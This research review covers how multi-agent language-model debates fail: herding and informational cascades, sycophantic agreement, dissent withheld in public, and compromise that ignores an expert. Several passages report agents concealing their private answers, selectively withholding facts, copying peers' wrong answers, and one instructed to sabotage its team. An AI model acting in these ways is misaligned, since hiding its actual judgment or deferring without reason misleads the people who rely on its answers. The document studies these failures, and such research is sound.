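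When every GPT-4o agent could read all the others, consensus took 5.8 rounds at α = 0 and only 2.9 at α = 1, where the formula ignores the neighbours completely. This does not fit the paper's claim that consensus tends to come faster when agents give less weight to their own verdicts. Since the agents still converged at α = 1, and faster, most of the convergence probably came from the models reading their neighbours' reports.

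### Dissent that agents do not voice

An agent may also state the majority's answer in the discussion and give a different one in private. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in nine models, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the main task, five agents formed a hiring panel. Their shared briefing favored the weaker of two candidates, and they could discover this only by pooling facts that individual agents held. In each of three rounds, each agent publicly recommended a candidate and could reveal one of its facts. A separate prompt asked for its recommendation again and stated that nobody on the panel would see the answer.

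The researchers counted an agent as withholding dissent if its previous private answer differed from the visible majority's but it then publicly gave the majority's answer. Agents withheld more when their instructions valued team cohesion and warned that contradicting the group had serious drawbacks. They withheld less when told that a lone correct dissent was more valuable than agreement. Discussion improved the panel's accuracy less in settings where withholding was high relative to a threshold the researchers derived from a mathematical model.

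They also controlled the rate directly with four of the models. When every agent that disagreed with the majority had to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. Preventing agents from withholding dissent raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had often differed. The other three models had little hidden dissent because they already gave the same answers in public and in private.

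The measure of "withholding" also counts agents that changed their minds because a peer had just revealed an important fact, since the researchers compare each agent's public statement with its private answer from the previous round. An agent is silently dissenting in the ordinary sense only if its new private answer still contradicts its public one. Even then, the private answer is a response to a different prompt, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that it is what the model believes.

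Panels gained more from discussion when the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. Agents that reasoned were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private as well as in public. They also tended to reveal facts that supported their own choice and withhold facts that pointed to the better candidate. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, revealed more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion, although it used them less well.

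### Premature agreement in failed debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer, to find out how often early agreement accompanies failure. The debates covered medicine, finance, coding and other subjects, and used open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. A language model did most of the labelling, and each debate could have several labels. In 83.4% of the debates, the group went wrong in how it reached agreement or made its decision. In 94.9%, the agents failed to recover from an error.

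These percentages mean little without a comparison, because debates that end correctly also contain errors. Pitre and colleagues therefore labelled 500 successful debates, using a prompt that did not reveal the outcome. They found premature consensus, where agents agree too early, in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones. They found faulty reasoning in 35% of each group. Consensus failures became more frequent after agents had read their peers' responses, while reasoning errors became less frequent.

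Some of the gap may come from the labelling. The labels for the failed debates came from the original procedure, which was designed to identify what had gone wrong, while the labels for the successful ones came from a prompt that did not assume failure. Quick agreement is also more likely to look premature when the answer is visibly wrong. The human annotators checked the labels on 200 failed debates, so their good agreement with the automatic labels does not show whether the comparison is fair.

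Pitre and colleagues also compared different versions of the system on the same questions. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate. Reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and reduced premature consensus.

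## Herding when agents answer one after another

When agents answer in turn, most of them have read someone else's answer before giving their own. An early mistake can then spread through the whole group, even if most agents would have answered correctly alone. This can happen even among rational people. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses the term "informational cascade" for the point at which a person does best to copy earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model, published the same year.

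### How a wrong cascade forms

Suppose people in a queue must each choose between A and B. Only one option is correct, and both are equally likely to be. Each person receives a private signal that points to the correct option with probability 2/3, independently of the other signals. People see all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose also that A is correct.

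1. The first person follows their signal, so everyone else can work out what it was.
2. The second person makes the same choice if their signal agrees with it. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two people both chose A, the third chooses A too, even with a signal for B. The first choice favors A by 2 to 1. The second favors it by only 5/6 ÷ 2/3, or 1.25 to 1, because it may have come from a coin toss. Together they favor A by 2.5 to 1, which outweighs a contrary signal of 2 to 1.
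4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A with either signal, and so learns nothing from that choice. They face the same odds of 2.5 to 1 and choose A as well, as does everyone after them.
5. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

The same reasoning produces a wrong cascade if the first two people both choose B. The probabilities for the first pair are

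both right = 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

both wrong = 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

split = 1 − 5/9 − 2/9 = 2/9

After a split, the next pair faces the same chances. The probability *w* that the queue eventually falls into a wrong cascade is therefore

*w* = 2/9 + (2/9 × *w*), so *w* = 2/7, or about 28.6%

| People who have chosen | Right cascade (%) | Wrong cascade (%) | No cascade yet (%) |
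|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.6 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 67.9 | 27.2 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 70.6 | 28.3 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 71.4 | 28.6 | 0 |

Even an infinitely long queue settles on the right answer only 71.4% of the time, hardly better than one person alone (66.7%). If people instead voted on their private signals without seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would be right 74.1% of the time in a group of three, 87.8% in a group of 11, and more than 99.9% in a group of 101. Condorcet's jury theorem describes this improvement with group size, and it depends on the signals being independent.

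The coin toss makes a wrong cascade somewhat more likely. If people followed their own signal whenever the evidence was balanced, the second choice would reveal as much as the first, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall to one in five. That chance would still not shrink as the queue got longer.

### How much evidence a cascade contains

Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this queue with one in which people see earlier signals as well as choices. The two behave identically until a cascade begins. After that, people who see only choices never reverse, but in the other queue each new signal adds to what everyone knows, and enough contrary signals will change people's minds.

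A cascade is therefore easy to break with new public evidence. If a hundred people have chosen A because the first two did, the odds in favor of A are still only 2.5 to 1. Showing everyone a single signal that favors B reduces the odds to 1.25 to 1. The next person will then choose B if their own signal also favors it.

For the same reason, a unanimous majority of seven peers deserves less weight if they answered in turn, since the last five may only have copied the first two. Having agents explain their answers should help, because explanations reveal more than bare choices do, but an agent that has adopted an earlier answer may leave out its own evidence against it.

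Cascades also form when the options have several possible values and the signals have several levels of strength. However, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that any signal can occur whatever the truth is, so no single signal is conclusive. If people occasionally received proof, one of them could end a wrong cascade by acting on it.

### Laboratory tests with people

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model by drawing balls from one of two urns. Each subject privately saw a draw, then publicly predicted which urn it came from, and earned money if correct. In most of the rounds where early predictions made it rational to ignore one's own draw, subjects did so and a cascade formed. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added versions that used majority rule or rewarded conformity. They also observed substantial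 cascades.

These subjects had an incentive to be right and a good reason to follow the others, so their behavior differs from that of Asch's subjects, who could see that the majority was wrong. A cascade can form without social pressure or poor reasoning.

### A theorem for language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, prove that a sequence of agents will herd in finite time with probability 1 under these assumptions:

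- The truth is one of a finite number of states, and each agent chooses from a finite set of actions.
- Each agent receives its own piece of text about the true state, such as one of a user's posts. A language model reduces the text to a simple reading, for example "hateful" or "not hateful", and the agents know how likely each reading is in each state.
- A separate program combines the reading with the public belief, which is the probability of each state given all earlier actions. It does this by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the lowest expected cost.
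- Later agents see the action but not the text or the reading, and they update the public belief accordingly.

Jain and Krishnamurthy define a cascade as the point after which the public belief never changes, and herding as the point after which every agent takes the same action. A cascade therefore implies herding. They use the martingale convergence theorem to prove that a cascade eventually occurs. In outline, the expected value of the public belief after the next action equals its present value, and a probability with this property must eventually settle. An informative action would shift the belief noticeably, so once it settles, the actions must have stopped conveying information.

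With two states and readings that are right 80% of the time, an agent uses its own reading only while the public belief in each state is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the favored state remains more likely even after a contrary reading. More accurate readings widen the range, so a cascade requires a stronger public belief. Letting each agent see the readings of a fixed number of its predecessors does not prevent herding, provided the agent ignores those predecessors' actions.

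In one demonstration, agents using the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B judged whether a user was spreading hate speech. The paper shows two runs with different starting beliefs, and both ended in a cascade, one of them on the wrong answer. In that run, the agents started with a 34% belief in the wrong state, and their readings were 80% accurate. A correct first reading then starts a correct cascade, while a wrong cascade needs two more wrong readings than correct ones. A wrong cascade should therefore form only about one time in 21, so the run shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

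The theorem guarantees that the agents will agree, possibly on the right answer. It also applies when a program updates the agents' beliefs by Bayes' rule. A model that reads earlier answers in its prompt may give them too much or too little weight, and only an experiment can show which.

### Songs recommended in sequence

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 13 models. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose which songs by unknown bands to download. Some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers generated 48 new songs and showed the models only the titles and lyrics.

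Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and favorite genres. It saw the 48 song titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent began. The agents exchanged no messages, and all agents in a population ran on the same model.

Each model went through 17 "worlds", all starting with no recommendations. One world was independent, with 1,440 agents who never saw recommendation counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts, but the titles appeared in random order. In eight strong-influence worlds, also of 720 agents each, the titles were listed from most to least recommended. The experiment used 168,480 agents in all.

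A song's share of recommendations in the independent world served as the measure of its appeal. To measure how far the shares *p* in another world departed from the independent shares *q*, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

This measure is zero when the shares are identical. Under strong influence, it averaged 1.62 for the eight models that did not reason before answering. It would have that value if every recommendation went to songs that together had received only 20% of the independent recommendations, with their relative popularity unchanged. The five reasoning models averaged about 0.5, which corresponds to songs that together had received about 61%.

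Worlds with the same model and songs also developed very differently. Making two strong-influence worlds match would require moving an average of 57% of the recommendations in one of them to other songs, compared with 7% for two random halves of the independent world. These percentages follow from the paper's measure of unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds.

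### The influence of early agents

The table shows two correlations for each population. One is between songs' shares in the influenced worlds and in the independent world. The other is between their shares among a world's first 30 agents and among all its later agents. The human figures come from the original Music Lab data.

| Population | With independent world, weak | With independent world, strong | First 30 with later agents, weak | First 30 with later agents, strong |
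|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| Other models, average | 0.487 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |

For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined what the other 690 would recommend, and the songs' appeal had little effect. Early and later choices could correlate even without influence, since good songs should be popular with both groups, but in that case the 1,440 independent agents should predict later choices better than the 30 early ones do. The early agents were the better predictor for all 13 models under strong influence and for all but GPT-5 under weak influence.

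Showing the counts was enough to cause herding in every model. Ordering the list by popularity increased divergence in all but Claude Sonnet 4.6, and unpredictability in all but Gemini 3 Flash. A habit of picking titles near the top of a list could explain part of this increase, but most models picked about equally from every position when the order was random. People favored the top much more, so the layout may have contributed more to the human results under strong influence.

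Models that scored higher on a general capability index departed less from their independent choices. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter fell just short of statistical significance. The more capable models were mostly reasoning models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce herding in the non-reasoning models.

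### Whether the cascades corrected themselves

Hashemi and colleagues split the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. In the model data, the later half was closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change in correlation under strong influence was near zero.

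For models such as GPT-5, this may be partly because there was little to correct, since their rankings stayed fairly close to the independent one. That explanation does not work for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers acknowledge that longer sequences might still have corrected themselves.

The experiments with people and agents differed in other ways. People heard real songs and chose how many to sample, while the agents read lyrics and always picked four. The agents' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence, but a fair test would give people the same lyrics and instructions as the agents.

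The mechanism also differs from the one in the 1992 model. An agent can recommend only the songs it has picked, so popular songs would gather more recommendations even if every agent judged the lyrics independently. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, which is consistent with this limit being partly responsible. The experiment shows that early choices can determine what a population of agents prefers. Since song recommendations have no correct answer, it doesn't show how often agents answering one after another would agree on a factual error.

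### Why order matters only when agents take turns

Suppose five agents would answer a question A, A, B, B and B if asked alone, and B is correct. If they answer simultaneously, the initial vote is three to two for B. If they answer in turn and treat earlier answers as the people in the queue do, the result depends on the order. When the two A agents speak first, all five say A. Averaged over every possible order and coin toss, the majority of spoken answers is wrong 30% of the time, even though most of the agents would have answered correctly alone.

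When agents answer one after another, only the first is sure to answer without peer influence, so a unanimous result does not show whether the others would have agreed on their own. Agents that answer simultaneously can still herd in later rounds, but by then each has given an initial answer that can still be used in a vote.

An instruction to disagree, like the one Liang and colleagues gave their second debater, should weaken herding. Without one, even a summary of earlier answers can influence later ones. Hashemi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which 100 agents rated a film in turn after seeing the average of the earlier ratings. The agents' ratings shifted towards that average.

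## Sycophancy and compromise between agents

Sycophancy is agreement at the expense of accuracy. An agent that copies earlier answers is not necessarily sycophantic, because it may be using them as evidence. Researchers first studied sycophancy in models talking to users, and several now blame it for wrong consensus between agents.

### From users to peers

Most chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, those responses will score well even when they are wrong.

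Models do give way to users. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B factual questions and replied to each answer with mild doubt but no argument, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model went from right to wrong on 21% of the questions and from wrong to right on 11%. It abandoned about 40% of its initially correct answers, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 52%.

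The role of training is less certain. Genadi and colleagues take the link between training and sycophancy from earlier research and did not test it. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) extend the link to peers in *CONSENSAGENT*, conjecturing that a model that has learned to agree with users might agree with any other answer it receives. This is plausible, since a debate prompt presents peers' answers much as it would a user's opinion. Du and colleagues' Llama agents also agreed less often without this training, but their two models may have differed in other ways. A better test would be to run the same debates with one model before and after the training.

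Another test could use the model's activations. Genadi and colleagues found a pattern that distinguished giving way from holding firm in a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Shifting the activations against this pattern reduced how often Llama abandoned its answers from 51.7% to 25.0%. If the same shift made agents hold firm against wrong peers, that would suggest a shared mechanism.

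### Measuring how disagreement ends

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, sort groups into four states:

- **Positive agreement:** all agents give the correct answer.
- **Negative agreement:** all agents give the same wrong answer.
- **Positive disagreement:** the agents differ, and at least one is correct.
- **Negative disagreement:** the agents differ, and none is correct.

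They then define two rates:

disagreement collapse rate = debates that start in positive disagreement and do not end in positive agreement ÷ debates that start in positive disagreement

negative agreement rate = positive disagreements after which no agent is correct in the next round ÷ all positive disagreements in the current round

Suppose two agents start in positive disagreement on 20 questions and revise once. Eight questions end in positive agreement, five stay in positive disagreement, six end in negative agreement and one in negative disagreement. The collapse rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the negative agreement rate is 7/20, or 35%.

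A high collapse rate can occur without sycophancy. Two agents that never changed their answers would have a collapse rate of 100% and a negative agreement rate of zero. Yao and colleagues describe the negative agreement rate as how often an agent abandons a correct answer, but their formula does not count some of these cases. If one agent is correct and the two swap answers, that agent has abandoned the correct answer, yet the group remains in positive disagreement.

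The experiments used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with five rounds of debate. Decentralised groups followed Du and colleagues' procedure. In judge-led groups, a Qwen judge read the debate and had to choose one of the debaters' answers. Each cell below gives accuracy, with the collapse rate in brackets, both in percent.

| Group | MMLU-Pro, decentralised | MMLU-Pro, judge-led | CommonsenseQA, decentralised | CommonsenseQA, judge-led |
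|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.6 (62.7) | 71.1 (45.8) | 83.6 (81.7) | 86.7 (41.3) |
| Two Llama | 62.0 (62.1) | 65.6 (36.8) | 83.7 (86.4) | 85.3 (41.2) |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 65.8 (55.3) | 72.3 (41.6) | 81.0 (80.4) | 86.5 (35.5) |
| Three Qwen | 72.1 (31.7) | 72.8 (36.4) | 85.6 (43.4) | 86.1 (50.0) |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0 (27.5) | 74.2 (36.8) | 85.9 (43.3) | 86.7 (59.1) |

Without a judge, debate between two agents gained little or nothing over a single Qwen agent, which scored 66.5% on MMLU-Pro and 85.5% on CommonsenseQA. Judges helped pairs the most, but the judges were not very good at settling disagreements. They failed in 35% to 46% of cases, while choosing at random between one right and one wrong answer would fail in 50%.

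In the decentralised groups, collapse was much rarer with three agents than with two, which Yao and colleagues interpret as resilience to sycophancy. But three agents that disagree can have a two-to-one majority for the correct answer, which is impossible with two agents, and majority herding is then enough to produce positive agreement.

To measure sycophancy more directly, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On CommonsenseQA, these scores correlated at 0.90 with the negative agreement rate. However, the two measures overlap because the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others. Scores were lowest in the first round and rose during the debate.

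### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues also varied agreeableness through eight versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. At one end of the scale, the "peacemaker" was told to please the other agents, even by compromising on facts. At the other end, the "troublemaker", despite its name, was only told to put accuracy and honesty ahead of agreement. The scale therefore changes how much priority the agent is told to give accuracy, as well as how agreeable it is told to be.

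Groups usually did worst when all the debaters were highly agreeable "peacemakers". The best groups tended to mix peacemakers with less agreeable "troublemakers" and to be less agreeable overall. When one Llama and two Qwen agents debated CommonsenseQA, for example, the best combination was one peacemaker and two troublemakers. But when one Qwen and one Llama agent debated the same questions, two troublemakers did best.

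The gains from choosing the right roles were small. For two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged from 82.0% with two peacemakers to 83.9% with the best of 45 combinations. Accuracy with no role instructions was 83.6%, so the best combination got about three more questions right out of roughly 1,200. With 45 combinations tried, that could easily be luck. For the Qwen and Llama pair, the range was 79.0% to 82.1%, and no combination matched a single Qwen agent. Roles mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for the mixed pair were 5.9 points apart.

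Changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference. This may be because a judge told to please the debaters cannot please both when they disagree, and the instruction does not specify which one to favor.

### Extra rounds and rewritten questions

Pitre and colleagues argue that sycophancy also makes debates longer and more expensive. In their preliminary experiments, pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini debated until they agreed or had completed five rounds. The researchers counted an agent as sycophantic if it copied its peer's answer without reasoning independently. This happened in 21% to 42% of interactions in the GPT debates, depending on the question set.

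Sycophancy can prolong a debate when agents answer simultaneously and each adopts the other's answer. In one example, two agents must say how a woman is related to her daughter's son. One answers "grandmother" and the other "mother", and in the next round they swap answers and still disagree. But such swaps made up only 10% to 15% of the cases. In most of the others, sycophancy shortened the debate because the agents quickly agreed on a wrong answer, with almost identical explanations. Question sets with more sycophancy also did not need more rounds. The family-relations questions had the highest sycophancy rate (42.3%) and took 3.0 rounds on average, while questions about finding books that meet several conditions had the lowest rate (21.2%) and took 3.3 rounds.

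In response, Pitre and colleagues built ConsensAgent, which checks whether agents stall, swap answers or copy explanations. If they do, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o rewrites the question. The researchers trained this model on practice questions with known answers, selecting the rewrites that most often led models to the correct answer. On test questions, it received only the original question.

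Rewriting lengthened the average question from 30 words to 100. It removed irrelevant details, clarified the required format and added steps for the agents to follow. For a question about whether it was ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine, the new version told agents to consider damage to the machine and whether the act reflected negligence, which comes close to giving away the expected answer, "unethical".

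On the questions about books, a mixed group using ConsensAgent reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 64% for the best ordinary debate. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, it scored about 61%, while GPT-4o alone scored 64% by refining its answers and voting on them. The ConsensAgent paper reports that sycophancy fell by 7% to 30%.

After a question was rewritten, agents needed only about one more round to agree. But counting the earlier rounds, ConsensAgent used more rounds than ordinary debate on five of the six sets. Its higher accuracy may also have little to do with sycophancy, because a clearer question can help even an agent working alone. Giving the rewritten questions to a single agent would help separate the effect of clearer questions from that of reduced sycophancy.

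### Compromise in place of expertise

Agreeable agents can also fail to follow a peer they should trust. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using three tasks from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, a team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. Lost at Sea is a similar task about a yacht fire, and in Student Body President the team ranks four candidates.

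In the main version, one of four agents received expert information about the items or candidates. The agents gave their own rankings, discussed them for four rounds and then voted. They ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. The table gives the average error, which is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Four experts together |
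|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so the discussion itself did not ruin the rankings. The rankings suffered when only one member had the information. Naming that member made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, even though the prompt told everyone to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid compromising. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human teams do match their best member once they know who it is.

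The transcripts contain many compromises. In one lunar discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit higher in the ranking, explaining that the crew would be on the Moon's sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent called these points valid but still proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and president tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more came closer to matching the expert. The correlations for Lost at Sea were weak and not significant.

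These correlations are not very surprising, since a team that moves away from a good ranking will usually make it worse. Better evidence comes from a program that searched for a more effective prompt. The prompt it eventually found told agents to copy the expert's lunar ranking exactly, which cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert's own error was 13.6. The agents could follow an expert much more closely, but only when the prompt left them little to discuss.

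Larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three tasks, whether or not they knew who the expert was. The researchers suggest that compromise may also have a benefit, because it dilutes a disruptive member's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. When they gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, performance fell very little. But the other agents could have outvoted a lone saboteur, and its ranking was bad enough for them to reject on their own judgment, so the experiment does not establish that compromise was responsible.

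### Teams of stronger models

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In these tests, the expert on each question was the model that did best on it. The ceiling in the table is the score a team would get if it chose a correct answer whenever a member had one.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ceiling |
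|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

Teams that did not know who the expert was fell short of the ceiling by 6.3% to 41.1%, though the paper's headline attributes these figures to teams that did know. When the expert was named, the shortfall was 3.7% to 24.2%, and the teams beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This was a generous hint, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the expert for each question.

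Without the hint, teams scored within two points of their best model on every benchmark except MATH-500. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% and the other three members scored 15% or less, yet the team reached 28%. These agents evidently gave their strongest member's answers considerable weight. The failure to use expertise is therefore much clearer in the ranking tasks, which used older, smaller models and, unlike multiple-choice questions, allowed agents to settle on a middle position.

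Pappu and colleagues hypothesize that training models to be helpful and agreeable may encourage them to compromise, but they did not compare the trained models with versions that lacked this training.

### Sycophancy or reasonable deference

Judging whether an agent is sycophantic requires knowing whether its response depends on how likely its peer is to be right. A change from a correct answer to a wrong one is not enough to show sycophancy, because an agent that defers to a more reliable peer will sometimes adopt its errors, even if deferring is the best policy. An agent can also copy a correct answer merely to agree, which would look like a successful correction.

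The three researchers behind *Debate or Vote* tested one part of this by hiding who wrote each answer. In Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), *When Identity Skews Debate*, five copies of a model debated, with each reading one peer's answer alongside its own. For cases where the two answers differed, the paper models the agent's choice as

rate of adopting the peer's answer − rate of keeping its own = [(belief in the peer's answer − belief in its own) + (weight on the peer − weight on itself)] ÷ total

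The beliefs are the agent's support for each answer before the exchange, and the weights are the support it adds because of who gave each answer. The total is its support after the update. When the agents are copies of one model, the difference in belief should average out over many exchanges, because either agent could equally well have given either answer. Any remaining gap in total support should then come from the labels "self" and "peer", which don't indicate which copy is right.

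With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. Removing the labels made the model switch from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but from a wrong answer to a peer's correct one only 14.9% less often. Across five models and four tasks, labels shifted agents towards their peer's answer in 18 of 20 comparisons.

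Batra and colleagues found the opposite effect when they swapped the labels. Agents gave more weight to text marked as their own. Llama-3.1-8B showed opposite effects in the two studies. The effect may depend on how the prompt asks agents to treat their peers' answers, so it is too early to say that agents generally favor their peers.

Hiding the author also cannot remove every unreasonable influence, since Hu and Qu found that models often adopt a wrong answer even when it is attributed to no one. A fuller test would show an agent the same answer under three descriptions: as coming from a peer that has been right 90% of the time, as coming from a peer that chose at random, and as a random string with no author. An agent that defers reasonably would shift strongly toward the answer only when it was attributed to the reliable peer. If the agent also shifted for the random peer, and by more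 than it did for the authorless string, sycophancy would be a much better explanation.

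## Errors that agents share before they talk

Agents can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. If a question misleads one copy of a model, it will probably mislead the other copies too, so a group may be unanimous before any agent has read another's answer.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports some extreme cases of shared error. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the three options every time. He had removed the passages the questions were about, so the model often had to guess. On three of the questions, it still chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Five copies debating one of these questions would all start with that option at least 95% of the time.

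### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with the same probability, greater than 1/2, and independently of the others, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the majority's probability of being right approaches 1.

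If five agents are each right with probability 0.6, the vote is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The vote is therefore right 68.3% of the time, and with 101 such agents it would be right about 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that if each agent is right less than half the time, adding agents makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

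The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not make votes independent, because voters who never influence one another may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of reasoning. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in a courtroom. If a witness lies convincingly, every juror hears the lie, however large the jury is.

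Copies of a model share the question and everything the model learned in training. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the effect on rough numerical estimates. On any one question, two samples from the same model deviated from the model's average estimate almost independently, but that average was often wrong. Across questions, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for samples from different models.

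### The effective number of votes

Let ρ be the correlation, across questions, between two agents' being right or wrong. For *K* agents,

effective number of votes = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

Batra and colleagues' formula for three agents is one case of this. With five agents and ρ = 0.5, the result is 5/3, or about 1.7 votes. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

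The formula is based on how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question. For *K* independent agents that are each right with probability *p*, the variance of this share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ, so the share varies as much as it would in a smaller group of independent agents.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that groups with the same correlation can have different error rates, so the correlation alone does not determine how often the vote is right. Each agent in the table below is right on 60% of questions, and ρ is 0.5 in the last two rows.

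| How the agents' errors are distributed | Vote of five correct (%) | Vote of a very large group correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent on all questions | 68.3 | 100 |
| All wrong on 1/4 of questions; each right 80% of the time on the rest | 70.7 | 75 |
| All right on 3/7 of questions; each right 30% of the time on the rest | 52.2 | 42.9 |

In the second row, voting cannot help on the quarter of questions that all the agents get wrong, but it removes most of the scattered errors on the rest. Five of these agents do slightly better than five independent ones, although they count as only 1.7 votes. In the third row, the agents are usually wrong on more than half of the questions, and voting makes the results on those questions worse. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of questions on which each agent is right less than half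 the time.

The formula also does not account for which wrong answers the agents give. Suppose an agent is right 40% of the time on four-option questions and its errors fall evenly on the other three options. It chooses the correct option twice as often as any other, so the most frequent answer in a large group of such agents will usually be correct, even without a majority. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that a calculation based only on right and wrong therefore gives a lower bound on the vote's accuracy. The correct option's lead shrinks when agents favor the same wrong answer.

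In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Working separately, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of these.

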